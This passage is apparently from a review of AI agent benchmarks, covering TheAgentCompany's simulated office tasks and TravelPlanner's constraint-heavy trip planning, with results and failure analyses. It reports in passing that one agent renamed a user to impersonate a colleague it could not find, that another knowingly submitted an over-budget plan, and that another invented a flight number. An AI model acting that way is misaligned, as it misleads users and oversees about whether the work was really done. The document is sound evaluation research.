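AutoVend's results come from three runs per model in a single simulated world, and the five models don't include the leaders on Vending-Bench 2. The comparison also favours the program, which uses textbook methods developed for this kind of stocking problem. The program couldn't run the machine in Vending-Bench 2 without help, because it can't answer a supplier's email.

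## TheAgentCompany: office tasks across several programs

TheAgentCompany gives agents 175 separate office tasks at a simulated software firm, such as scheduling a meeting, filling in a tax form or setting up a database server. Each would take a person from ten minutes to several hours. Vending-Bench instead gives an agent one simple job for a simulated year.

Xu and colleagues argue that agents and people find different tasks hard. Most people would find it easier to fill in a spreadsheet or collect answers from co-workers than to write software, but the agents did better on the software tasks. They had the most trouble with talking to colleagues, using complicated professional software, and doing work that models have few public examples to learn from because companies do it in private. If this is right, a model's programming skill is a poor guide to how much of an ordinary office job it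 could do.

### The simulated firm

The firm develops databases, a search engine and AI software. It has four internal websites, all running open-source programs that researchers can install on their own machines and reset:

- GitLab hosts the firm's code and technical wiki.
- ownCloud stores files and lets staff edit documents and spreadsheets in a browser.
- Plane keeps track of issues (bugs and other work to be done) and of sprints, the short periods into which the firm divides its work.
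- RocketChat is the firm's messaging system.

Xu and colleagues filled these sites with data from real software projects and material they wrote themselves. The agent also has a local workspace, like a work laptop, with a browser, a code editor and a command line.

The staff list names 17 colleagues, each with a job and most with a list of responsibilities. For example, Sarah Johnson is the chief technology officer and David Wong is the finance director. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays all 17 colleagues. The agent is on the list too, with its role, responsibilities and project each listed as "All".

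Colleagues often have information that the task description leaves out, so the agent has to message them. In one task, it has to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who is free only on Thursday. In the paper's example, the agent asks both when they are free and proposes 10:30 on Thursday, and both confirm.

### Choosing and building the tasks

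Xu and colleagues used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to decide what kind of firm to simulate. They estimated the total value of each occupation's work by multiplying the number of people in it by their median salary. Software developers, financial managers, general managers and registered nurses all ranked high. The researchers ruled out nursing and other physical work, and chose a software company because, besides developers, it employs people in many of the remaining occupations.

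The tasks came from O*NET's lists, the team's own experience and brainstorming with language models. There are 69 software tasks, 29 in human resources (HR), 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and 8 others. Ten working software engineers helped write the software tasks, and two senior HR and administrative staff helped with the HR, administration and finance tasks.

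Twenty people spent about 3,000 hours, or roughly 17 hours per task, building the benchmark over more than two months. For each task, they wrote a description and a list of checkpoints, added any missing files to the firm's websites, and programmed the setup and the grader. They had to provide screenshots proving that a correct solution earned full marks. Someone who hadn't written the tasks then checked that the points reflected the importance of each step.

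TheAgentCompany also includes deliberate obstacles in some tasks. Some administrative and HR tasks contain traps that could fool a person as well as an agent, and some programming tasks start with a badly configured environment.

### Checkpoints and the score

Each checkpoint is worth a set number of points. In an example from the paper's appendix, the agent manages a sprint for RisingWave, one of the firm's database projects. It earned these points:

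| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| Find the unfinished issues in Plane and move them to the next sprint | 2 of 2 |
| Notify the people responsible for those issues on RocketChat | 1 of 1 |
| Copy the code from GitLab and run a script that measures how much of it the tests cover | 1 of 2 |
| Write a summary report and share it on ownCloud | 0 of 2 |
| Revise the report using feedback from a simulated project manager | 0 of 1 |

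The agent copied the code but couldn't run the script, and it never produced the report. It therefore earned 4 of the 8 points. The score for a task is:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × C

C is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The sprint run scores 0.5 × 4/8 + 0 = 0.25. On a task with five points, an agent gets 0.5 × 4/5 = 0.4 for earning four points and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for earning all five, so the last point adds 0.6 while each earlier one adds 0.1. Xu and colleagues wanted to give credit for progress but much more for finishing.

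Some checkpoints concern how the agent works as well as what it produces. In one task, the agent completes a section of a US tax form for research credits. It earns five points for answering all 16 questions correctly and three for asking David Wong about two ambiguous ones. An agent that guessed the ambiguous answers correctly without asking him would score 0.31 under the formula.

Most checks are short Python programs that inspect the websites, the workspace or the record of the agent's actions. They can confirm, for example, that the agent copied the right code or that a server is running. In 51 tasks, a language model, again Claude 3.5 Sonnet, helps with grading, mostly where the result is free text. In the sprint task, it would have judged whether the report was clear and complete and took account of the manager's feedback. A program first looks for expected keywords, and the model is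 used only if the program doesn't find them.

### What the agents completed

In the harness version that the original paper used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing 24.0% of the tasks. Xu and colleagues added newer models in 2025. These are the results for six of the twelve models, all running in a harness called OpenHands:

| Model | Tasks completed | Score | Steps per task | Cost per task |
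|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 27.2 | $4.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 36.4% | 27.8 | $4.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 34.4% | 29.2 | $6.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 19.0% | 39.9 | $0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 16.7% | 14.6 | $1.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 12.8% | 20.9 | $0.90 |

The two percentages together show how far the agents got when they failed. The formula implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro earned on average about 48% of the points in a task. It earned all of them in the 30% of tasks that it completed, so it must have averaged only about 26% in the others, which means that most of its failures were not close to completion.

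Better harnesses later raised scores. Soni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, added screenshots of web pages, a file viewer and regular planning prompts to OpenHands. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's completion rate rose from 26.3% to 30.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 33.1%. They ran the tests only once because of the cost, and the two models' scores with these additions differ by only four tasks.

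GPT-5 completed only 26.3% of the tasks in the same harness, although it easily beat the Claude models on GAIA, the test of general assistants. Soni and colleagues suspect that the harness caused the low score. To save space, it kept only the latest web page in the prompt. The Claude models wrote their findings in short notes that stayed in the prompt, but GPT-5 often recorded its findings in its private reasoning, which the harness discarded after each step. GPT-5 then repeated work until it ran out of steps.

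The highest published result seems to be 41.1% of tasks completed, with a score of 51.8%. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) report it in *Learning on the Job*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their harness, a second agent checks each part of the work and writes notes on what succeeded. The first agent went through 18 of the 175 tasks three times to build up these notes, then used them on the whole benchmark.

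The result therefore includes tasks the agent had practised. Without those 18, its completion rate would be about 38%, still higher than any of the others. The notes also seem to help with unfamiliar work. On 12 hard tasks the agent hadn't practised, its score was 33.4% with the notes and 23.7% without them. But GPT-4o, rather than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played the colleagues in these runs, so the comparison with earlier results isn't exact.

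There appear to be no published results for the leading models of late 2026. Anyone can submit results to the project's repository, The Agent Company's *TheAgentCompany Experiments*, and the team will check a random subset on request. When OpenTrain, a website that tracks research code, looked at the repository in May 2026, nobody had updated it since November 2025. The 30% and 41% figures come from 2025 models and are probably well below what current models could score.

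### Where the agents failed

This table breaks down the share of tasks that the paper's two best models completed. A task can need several programs, so it may be counted in more than one of the first four rows.

| | Number of tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program** | | | |
| Plane | 17 | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| GitLab | 71 | 33.8% | 23.9% |
| RocketChat | 79 | 29.1% | 29.1% |
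| ownCloud | 70 | 12.9% | 11.4% |
| **Type of job** | | | |
| Project management | 28 | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| Software | 69 | 37.7% | 30.4% |
| Human resources | 29 | 34.5% | 27.6% |
| Data science | 14 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Administration | 15 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Other | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Finance | 12 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Xu and colleagues single out RocketChat and ownCloud as the programs that most models struggled with. The evidence is strong for ownCloud. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 13% of the tasks that needed ownCloud (9 of 70) and 42% of those that didn't (44 of 105).

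RocketChat made much less difference. Gemini completed 29% of the tasks that needed it and 31% of the rest, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 29% and 24%. GPT-4o did worse on the RocketChat tasks, completing 5% of them and 11% of the others, so chat may have been an obstacle for some earlier models.

RocketChat tasks are also an imperfect measure of social skill. Seventy-nine tasks need RocketChat, but simulated colleagues took part in only 41 tasks in an early version of the benchmark, so many of the 79 probably involve only posting a message or setting up a channel.

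### An introduction and a pop-up window

In one run, for example, an agent had to introduce itself to people at the firm. It asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should speak to next, and he suggested Chen Xinyi. The agent then treated the task as finished and stopped without writing to her.

Alex also seems to have made a mistake when he described Chen Xinyi as a member of the frontend team, since the staff list has her as the human resources manager. The agent was still at fault, because it had her name and could have messaged her.

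The ownCloud site opens with a welcome pop-up that the user has to close. OpenHands gave the agent a text description of the page rather than a picture, and the agent got stuck trying to click the "x". An agent in the other harness that Xu and colleagues tested could see the page and had less trouble with the pop-up, but it more often clicked the wrong thing on complicated pages.

Yang and colleagues' agent worked out ways around such problems and wrote them down. In one note on ownCloud, it recommends opening a folder by its web address instead of clicking through to it, and pressing Escape if a window gets in the way. An agent that can't reach a file it needs to read or edit can fail the whole task, so even simple advice like this can prevent a failure.

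Soni and colleagues counted how often each kind of problem occurred. They examined 60 tasks that their agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had failed or had done worse on than the original OpenHands agent. These were the errors they found:

- 58.5% involved getting stuck while browsing, because of pop-ups or files that the agent couldn't find or download.
- 24.6% involved misunderstanding the task, which led the agent to stop early or do only part of it.
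- 9.2% were bugs in code that the agent wrote.
- 7.7% were errors in dealing with colleagues, such as ignoring an instruction or messaging the wrong person.

By this count, office software was a much bigger obstacle than colleagues. The categories can overlap, since the agent that never wrote to Chen Xinyi both ignored a colleague's advice and stopped early. But even if every misunderstanding were counted as a social failure, browsing would still account for most errors. The sample covers one model in one harness and leaves out tasks on which the agent succeeded, including any that required a long conversation.

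Agents can sometimes handle such conversations well. In one of Yang and colleagues' runs, a 2025 agent had to create an issue in GitLab, but the task named only one contact, Li Ming. The agent learned from him which two other colleagues had the remaining details, and consulted them. It then discovered that Li Ming had no GitLab account, created one for him and assigned him the issue. The run took more than 100 actions and succeeded, although a single success doesn't show how reliably the agent could do this.

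Other agents did something worse when they got stuck. One couldn't find the right person on RocketChat, so it renamed another user to that person's name.

### Is training data the reason?

Xu and colleagues suggest that agents did better on software tasks partly because model developers have concentrated on programming, which well-known benchmarks measure. Plenty of public code is also available for training, while administrative and financial records usually stay inside companies.

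This explanation fits the low results in administration and finance. Both categories are small, so one more success in finance would raise a model's rate there by eight percentage points. But Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 3 of the 27 tasks in the two categories combined, compared with 26 of the 69 software tasks, a difference too large to dismiss as chance.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Human resources records are also private, but Gemini completed 34.5% of the HR tasks, nearly as high a share as in software. It completed only 14.3% of the data science tasks, even though data science should benefit from public code and tutorials as much as software engineering does.

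Difficulty with office software could explain more of this pattern. Administrative, financial and data science tasks often involve spreadsheets, forms or scanned documents, many of them on ownCloud. An agent may know how to calculate a budget and still fail because it can't open the file. Xu and colleagues don't report results by job and program together, so readers can't separate the two explanations.

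A later paper, *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025), adapted the tasks so that agents could use purpose-built tools instead of a text-based browser. This raised the average result by 13.8 percentage points. The models were the same, so the browser must have caused a good part of the original failures.

The comparison between software and office work is also less clear than the categories suggest, because many "software" tasks are office chores. In Yang and colleagues' task-by-task results, their agent closed all the open issues in GitLab, added a wiki page and deleted an old branch of the code. It did badly on much of the advanced programming, earning none of the 10 points for implementing Raft, a method for keeping several servers in agreement, and 1 of 12 for a component that manages a database's memory. It did complete some real programming tasks, such as adding a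 new function to a server.

Agents did well on some clerical tasks, especially in GitLab and Plane, and failed many of the most technical tasks, so their high success rate in software doesn't show that they found expert work easier than clerical work. The program an agent had to use seems to have mattered at least as much as the profession the task came from.

Newer benchmarks support the same conclusion. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents do business tasks through tool calls, and eight of the sixteen models tested completed more than 80% of the 555 tasks. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), agents carry out long, repetitive tasks by operating a computer. The best agent, built on GPT-5.4, completed 11.5% of the tasks, while people completed 82.6%. The two benchmarks differ in task length and content as well as interface, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much the interface matters.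 But tedious work in ordinary software was clearly still hard for some capable models in 2026.

### The limits of the test

Xu and colleagues claim that agents struggle with work people find easy. People completed every task to confirm that it was possible, but the team didn't record how well or how quickly they worked. The claim therefore rests on the general belief that programming takes more training than administration, which may not hold for these tasks. Closing a list of GitLab issues takes little training, and a person could easily make mistakes on a long tax form.

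The tasks are also more clearly defined than much office work. Xu and colleagues describe them as "on the more straightforward side" because a program has to be able to check the results, so the benchmark leaves out tasks such as thinking of a new product or designing a large system. Each description is meant to be clear enough that a person wouldn't need to ask the user what they wanted. Real managers often give vaguer instructions, and working out what they mean is part of the job.

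TheAgentCompany tests only two harnesses and acknowledges that others might perform differently, as the later results confirm. The researchers wrote most of the tasks from their own knowledge of workplaces like the one the benchmark simulates, so the tasks may differ from what employees at real companies do.

TheAgentCompany may also be easier than a real workplace because its team added files that tasks needed and the firm lacked. In a real company, useful documents exist for other reasons and are scattered among many irrelevant ones. *WorkWorlds* (2026) tested the effect of this difference on eight tasks. Agents worked either in a full simulated company that existed before the tasks or in an environment that an expert had built around the task. They met 8 to 9 percentage points more of the requirements in the tailored environments, mainly because they found the necessary information more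 often. TheAgentCompany lies somewhere between the two, since all its tasks share one firm and an agent may have to search through files meant for other tasks.

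## TravelPlanner: plans that must meet every constraint

TravelPlanner's main score counts a plan as a success only if it meets every constraint, including those the user didn't mention. It gives no partial credit because a trip with a good hotel and good restaurants is still a failure if the traveller has no way home. TheAgentCompany, by contrast, gives an agent points for finishing part of a task.

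Xie and colleagues argue that the agents of early 2024 failed because they couldn't keep track of many constraints while gathering information. The choice of hotel affects the budget and the number of nights in a city, so an agent that considers one requirement at a time is likely to break another. They compare agents to people, who also do worse when they multitask. The best agent they tested produced a correct plan for only 6 of 1,000 requests, although they think most people could plan such a trip with the right tools and enough time.

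### The trips and the database

Each query is a short request, such as a three-day trip from Tulsa to Houston for one person with $1,000. The queries fall into nine groups, which combine three trip lengths with three levels of difficulty. A three-day trip visits one city. Trips of five and seven days visit two and three cities in one state, and the agent has to choose the cities. The difficulty depends mainly on the number of hard constraints:

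- Easy queries are mostly for one person and have only a budget.
- Medium queries are for two to eight people and add one constraint, on cuisine, room type or house rules.
- Hard queries add three constraints to the budget, which can include a ban on flying or driving.

The training set has 45 queries, five from each group, each with a human-written plan. The validation set has 180 queries, 20 from each group, and the test set has the remaining 1,000.

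The agent gathers information with six search tools:

| What the tool finds | Records |
|---|---|
| Cities in a state | 312 |
| Flights between two cities on a given date | 3,827,361 |
| Driving distance, time and cost | 17,603 |
| Restaurants in a city | 9,552 |
| Attractions in a city | 5,303 |
| Accommodation in a city | 5,064 |

The agent also has a notebook, where it saves search results. When the agent has finished searching, the model writes the whole plan from the notebook, without access to any search results the agent didn't save.

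The database mixes real and invented information. The flights are real and date from March 2022, but Xie and colleagues generated each price by multiplying the distance by a random number. They took restaurants and rooms from public datasets and assigned them to cities at random, so a room in Bushwick, Brooklyn, can be listed in Charlotte. These changes make the trips less realistic but prevent a model from answering from memory.

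### Stated and unstated constraints

There are five kinds of hard constraint: the budget, the type of room, the house rules (such as allowing pets or young children), the cuisines and the means of transport. The eight commonsense constraints apply to every trip:

| Commonsense constraint | Example of a plan that breaks it |
|---|---|
| All information comes from the database | The agent invents a flight number |
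| The plan is complete | One night has no accommodation |
| Activities are in that day's city | The traveller has lunch in Houston after flying home at 8:20 a.m. |
| The route makes sense | A trip from Oakland ends in Tucson |
| Restaurants don't repeat | Lunch on day 1 and breakfast on day 2 are at the same café |
| Attractions don't repeat | The traveller visits the same museum twice |
| Forms of transport are compatible | The traveller flies out and drives their own car back |
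| Stays are long enough | The plan books two nights in a room with a three-night minimum |

The agent's prompt asks for a plan that agrees with common sense, but it doesn't list all eight constraints.

Xie and colleagues took several steps to make sure that every query had a solution:

1. They chose the cities, dates and constraints at random and set a rough budget.
2. GPT-4 turned these details into an ordinary request.
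3. Twenty graduate students wrote plans for the requests, earning $0.80 per plan on average. A plan counted only if it passed the same program that later graded the agents.
4. Xie and colleagues reviewed every request and plan, and replaced the rough budget with one based on the cost of the student's plan.

The last step made the queries harder, because the rough budgets had often left room for many different plans.

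### A plan that costs too much

In one query, a person wants a three-day trip from Detroit to San Diego for at most $3,000. The agent in this run already had all the travel information, plus a tool that calculates the cost of a day's plan. Its first plan cost $1,412 for day 1, $721 for day 2 and $1,114 for day 3, or $3,247 in total.

The agent noticed that this was over budget. It chose a cheaper lunch, which saved $9, and then a cheaper breakfast, which saved $22, but the total was still $3,216. It treated the flights and hotel as fixed, although they were the most expensive parts of the trip. It then reasoned that "it may be acceptable to slightly exceed the budget" and submitted the plan.

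This agent didn't forget the budget. It calculated the overspend correctly but looked for savings in the wrong place and gave up.

### Four measures of success

To grade a plan, GPT-4 Turbo converts it into a fixed format and a program checks each constraint. Xie and colleagues report four measures:

- The delivery rate is the share of queries for which the agent produces any plan within 30 steps.
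- The micro pass rate is the share of individual constraints that the plans meet.
- The macro pass rate is the share of plans that meet all the constraints of one type, either commonsense or hard.
- The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet all the constraints of both types.

If plan p meets m_p of the n_p constraints that apply to it, and there are N plans, the micro and macro rates are:

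micro = (sum of m_p over all plans) / (sum of n_p over all plans)

macro = (number of plans with m_p = n_p) / N

If the San Diego plan had no other faults, it would meet all eight commonsense constraints and fail its only hard constraint. It would raise the commonsense rates, lower the hard rates and count as a failure in the final pass rate.

The micro and macro rates can differ widely. If every plan breaks one of the eight commonsense constraints, the micro rate is 7/8, or 87.5%, but the macro rate is 0%. If half the plans are perfect and the rest break two constraints each, the micro rate is still 87.5%, but the macro rate is 50%. Readers can therefore infer little from a high micro rate about how many plans a traveller could use.

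### The original results

These are the results on the test set, in per cent. In the easier mode, the prompt contains all the information the agent needs, and the cities are those in the human-written plan.

| | Delivery | Commonsense micro / macro | Hard micro / macro | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent gathers information** | | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.1 | 63.3 / 2.0 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 0.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.8 | 57.9 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0 |
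| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.2 | 32.2 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini Pro | 39.1 | 24.9 / 0 | 0.6 / 0.1 | 0 |
| **Information supplied** | | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100 | 80.6 / 15.2 | 44.3 / 23.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 93.7 | 64.7 / 7.9 | 10.6 / 4.7 | 2.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 99.3 | 67.0 / 3.7 | 3.9 / 1.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 59.5 / 2.7 | 9.5 / 4.4 | 0.6 |
| **Program that picks the cheapest options** | 100 | 72.0 / 0 | 52.4 / 31.8 | 0 |

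The simple program met all the hard constraints more often than GPT-4 Turbo did, because cheap choices help keep a plan within budget. But none of its plans met all the commonsense constraints, probably because it kept choosing the same cheapest restaurant.

GPT-4 Turbo's final pass rate was about seven times as high when it didn't have to search for information. Even then, more than 95% of its plans failed, so searching can't be the main reason for the low scores.

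Some failures began with a small mistake that the agent didn't correct. One agent, planning a trip from Syracuse to Georgia in March 2022, searched for flights in 2023. It found no flights, concluded that none existed, and wrote a plan with a made-up flight number, F1234567. Other agents got stuck repeating an action after the tool had reported an error. Of GPT-4 Turbo's tool-use errors, 37.3% were invalid actions and 6.0% were repetitive loops. Weaker models also called tools with the wrong arguments.

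Agents often stopped searching too early. A seven-day trip involves four journeys between cities. On average, GPT-4 Turbo's notebook contained 0.8 flight searches and 1.2 driving searches for such a trip, enough for two journeys at most. The model then had to leave out the missing details or invent them.

Agents also mixed up details when the information was in the prompt. One agent used the same flight number for the outward and return journeys.

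### Too many constraints, or a few difficult ones?

The gap between micro and macro pass rates would appear even if meeting one constraint had no effect on meeting the others. When GPT-4 Turbo was given the information, its pass rates for the eight commonsense constraints ranged from about 32% to 100%. If its failures had been independent, about 12% of its plans would have met all eight; 15.2% did. Xie and colleagues take the gap as a sign that agents overlook some constraints while they satisfy others, but the low macro rate doesn't show that the constraints interfered with each other.

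A few constraints caused many of the failures. GPT-4 Turbo never repeated an attraction, but about two thirds of its plans broke the minimum-stay rule. In *Smart Language Agents in Real-World Planning*, Miin and Wei (2024) expanded its prompt to include the constraints it broke most often, and reorganised the travel information into clearer tables. Its final pass rate on the validation set rose from 5.6% to 12.8%. The tables may explain part of that gain, but some of the original failures probably came from rules that the agent hadn't been told to check.

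Another experiment by Xie and colleagues supports their diagnosis better. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the cost tool and had it reflect on its failed attempts. On the validation set, the share of plans that met all the hard constraints rose from 22.2% to 40.0%, but the share that met all the commonsense constraints fell from 17.2% to 6.1%. The agent delivered fewer plans, which explains part of the fall but not most of it. More attention to cost seems to have made the agent worse at following the other rules.

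Xie and colleagues also suggest that, more fundamentally, agents fail because a language model writes a plan from beginning to end, so it can't easily explore alternatives before it commits to a hotel or flight. They recommend methods that let an agent go back and change earlier choices.

### Letting a program handle the constraints

A model doesn't have to keep track of every constraint if ordinary software can do it. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, use a language model mainly as a translator. Their system works in four steps:

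1. The model breaks the request down into instructions in plain English.
2. It turns the instructions into code that looks up the travel data and expresses each constraint mathematically.
3. A program called an SMT solver searches for a combination of choices that satisfies all the constraints, or proves that none exists. (SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, a way of combining logic with arithmetic.)
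4. The model turns the solution into a readable plan.

For example, a five-day trip to two cities has three journeys. If the days are numbered from 0 to 4, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the days of the journeys, the code requires:

d₁ = 0, d₃ = 4 and 0 < d₂ < 4

The budget becomes a similar condition, requiring the total cost to be at most the stated amount. A solver given the San Diego query could not return a plan costing $3,216, because it would reject every combination above $3,000.

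With Claude 3 Opus as the translator, this system had a final pass rate of 93.9% on the test set. With GPT-4 as the translator, the rate was 97.0% when the model first summarised the request in a structured form. OpenAI's o1-preview, a stronger model that reasons at length before answering, scored 10.0% on the validation set without a solver, even with the information supplied.

Another approach leaves the planning to the model but has a program check the result. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are good at proposing ideas but need outside verifiers to check them. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applies this to TravelPlanner by turning the benchmark's constraints into programs that check each plan. The model writes a plan, the programs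 list what is wrong with it, and the model tries again, up to ten times.

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea by having Gemini 1.5 models generate many plans, then combine and improve the better ones over several generations. This method solved 99.9% of the test set.

The table compares final pass rates on the validation set. All the models working alone had the information supplied.

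| Method | Model | Alone | With help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, up to ten rounds | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| Checker, up to ten rounds | GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Checker, up to ten rounds | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Checker | o1-preview | 10.0% | 65% |
| Solver | GPT-4 | 4.4% | 93.3% |
| Evolutionary search | Gemini 1.5 | – | 100% |

The GPT-4o and Claude figures come from a follow-up study, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024). Claude solved none of the 60 hardest queries on its own and 12 with the checker.

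### Does this refute the diagnosis?

The solver results are consistent with Xie and colleagues' account of what a model can't do alone. The same kind of model that almost always fails to write a correct plan can usually describe the constraints correctly, and the solver then uses that description to find a plan.

The checker results suggest that the models were closer to succeeding than their scores implied. The checker pointed out mistakes but didn't choose any hotels or flights, so o1-preview found the extra solutions itself when its pass rate rose from 10% to 65%. Some of the gain may come from having more attempts, but the model could evidently produce many plans that met every constraint.

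If an agent is a model together with its harness, a solver or checker is part of the agent. By that definition, the diagnosis was wrong about what agents can do, though it was right about models in the simple harnesses of early 2024.

These methods depend on someone knowing all the rules in advance. Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmark's own grading code as their checkers, so the model got feedback from the same code that graded its plans. They found that GPT-4 Turbo could write such checkers with only minor corrections, but it needed a description of what each one should check. Hao and colleagues wrote detailed examples for their translator, although the system still solved 86.7% of the validation queries after another model had reworded the instructions. A real traveller may have requirements that nobody has written down, such as not wanting to change hotels every night.

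The comparison also doesn't test whether a model can keep track of constraints while it searches, which is part of the original task. In Gundawar and colleagues' tests, the agent didn't have to search for anything. In Hao and colleagues' system, the code looks up whatever the solver needs, so the model never has to decide when it has enough information.

### Training a model to plan

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) do test this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*. They trained small Qwen2.5 models, which had to gather their own information and had no solver or checker during the test.

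In training, the model first learned from 1,198 successful runs by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It then practised on about 1,000 new queries through reinforcement learning. It made eight attempts at each query, and training reinforced the attempts with higher scores. The largest model did best when an attempt could earn credit for meeting some of the constraints as well as for a perfect plan.

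The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had a final pass rate of 0.1% before training, 19.7% after the first stage and 62.8% after the second. Most of its remaining failures involved hard constraints. It met all the hard constraints in 66.5% of its plans and all the commonsense constraints in 87.4%. Wu and colleagues report that leading general-purpose models such as Kimi-K2.5 scored below 15%.

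This is better evidence against the diagnosis than the solver results. The trained model also writes its plans from beginning to end, so doing so can't be what made the 2024 models fail so often. But it was trained on the same database as the test, with rewards based on the same constraints, so it may have learned TravelPlanner's rules rather than a general ability to handle many constraints.

Reinforcement learning had mixed effects on other tasks. The best travel planner's average fell from 41.9% to 36.7% on seven sets of knowledge questions that require searching Wikipedia. A version that earned credit only when it met every constraint of a given type scored slightly lower on TravelPlanner, at 58.9%, but its average on the questions rose to 42.9%.

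Models without this training can still make the same mistakes. *Planner-R1* (2025), another study of reinforcement learning on TravelPlanner, includes plans in which GPT-5 chose the same restaurant twice, left out the journey home or invented hotel names. Trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters avoided these errors in some of the examples, although the smaller one went over a $6,900 budget. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often each model fails.

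*HiMAP-Travel* (2026) combines training with simple outside help. Several agents plan different days at the same time, while the harness keeps a shared record of the money spent, the places chosen and the transport used. If an agent proposes a restaurant already included on another day, or a choice that exceeds the budget, the harness rejects it and returns the reason, so the agent can correct the problem before the plan is finished.

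None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better without special training. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the original benchmark as already solved by solver-based methods because its tasks and constraints were relatively simple. That is true when software handles the constraints, but a model that has to search and plan by itself still has room to improve on 62.8%.

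### What newer travel benchmarks add

A plan can pass all of TravelPlanner's checks and still be unpleasant to follow, because they don't test whether lunch is at a reasonable hour or whether the traveller has to cross the city to get from each attraction to the next.

*TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with 1,000 queries covering 140 US cities. Its data include real locations, public transport stops and events such as concerts. Each query also describes the traveller's style and interests. Besides the usual pass rates, TripCraft has five scores for the quality of a plan, which cover meal times, the length of visits, distance from public transport, the order of activities and how well the choices suit the traveller.

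Even with the information supplied, GPT-4o's final pass rate was only 3.5% for three-day trips, 1.7% for five-day trips and 0% for seven-day trips. When Chaudhuri and colleagues gave it the typical times and lengths of meals and visits, its meal score for seven-day trips rose from 0.61 to 0.80. But its final pass rate for three-day trips fell from 3.5% to 1.7%, another sign that focusing on some requirements can make a plan worse on others.

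The score for the order of activities counts how many changes would turn the agent's list of places into the list in a human-written plan, so a sensible route can score badly just because the annotator chose different places.

Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, TravelBench, tests whether an agent asks for information when it needs it and refuses tasks it can't complete. Its requests come from four months of records from Amap, a Chinese map service. The agent can complete 500 of the tasks alone, and in another 500 it needs to ask a simulated user about preferences. A further 100 are impossible with the tools and information available. TravelPlanner has no tasks of the last two kinds, because its user never replies and every query has a solution.

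Qwen-Plus had the best overall score, 76.3 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.1 with 75.0. Models that did well on solvable tasks didn't always recognise impossible ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 83 on both kinds of solvable task but recognised only 51% of the impossible ones. An early version of Kimi K2 recognised 94% of them but scored only 50 on the tasks that required a conversation. The impossible tasks may favour Qwen-Plus and GPT-5.1, which were among the three models used to decide which tasks were impossible. A language model graded the solvable tasks, so these scores aren't comparable with TravelPlanner's pass rates.

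In *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the constraints change during the conversation. The benchmark has 153 conversations with 570 user messages, set in 40 Chinese cities. A traveller may reduce the budget or add a companion, or bad weather may force a change of plan. The agent has to revise a minute-by-minute itinerary without breaking earlier requests that still apply. It may also need to ask a question or explain that no solution exists.

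Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the strongest of the 18 models overall, could usually tell when it needed to replan. But when the weather or another outside event changed, its new plans scored only 0.60 out of 1 for doing what the situation required. In the conversations with the most accumulated changes, that score fell to 0.41 after an ambiguous message. These results support a narrower version of Xie and colleagues' diagnosis, in which capable models can meet most constraints at first but lose some when they revise a plan.

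Gemini met the budget, date and hotel requirements in at least 95% of cases. But 24% of the plans that Chen and colleagues counted as valid contained a transport error, so at least that share of them would fail under TravelPlanner's all-or-nothing scoring.

Trip+ also uses language models to simulate how a particular traveller would experience each activity. The best average score was 0.52 out of 1, and 97% of Gemini's valid plans caused fatigue in these simulations. Chen and colleagues had people check a sample of the judgments, but they acknowledge that a language model can't experience real tiredness. The 0.52 is hard to judge without knowing what an experienced travel agent's plans would score.

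## Why longer tasks fail more often

Agents complete fewer long tasks than short ones. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, for example, success fell almost to zero on repairs that needed more than seven actions. There are at least four possible reasons, and different benchmarks provide the best evidence for each:

- Small errors add up. Every step carries some risk, and a longer task has more steps. TravelPlanner shows this best, because a plan contains dozens of details and a single wrong one makes it fail.
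- One misreading derails the whole run. In Vending-Bench, agents that misread a delivery date often spent the rest of the run on an imaginary problem.
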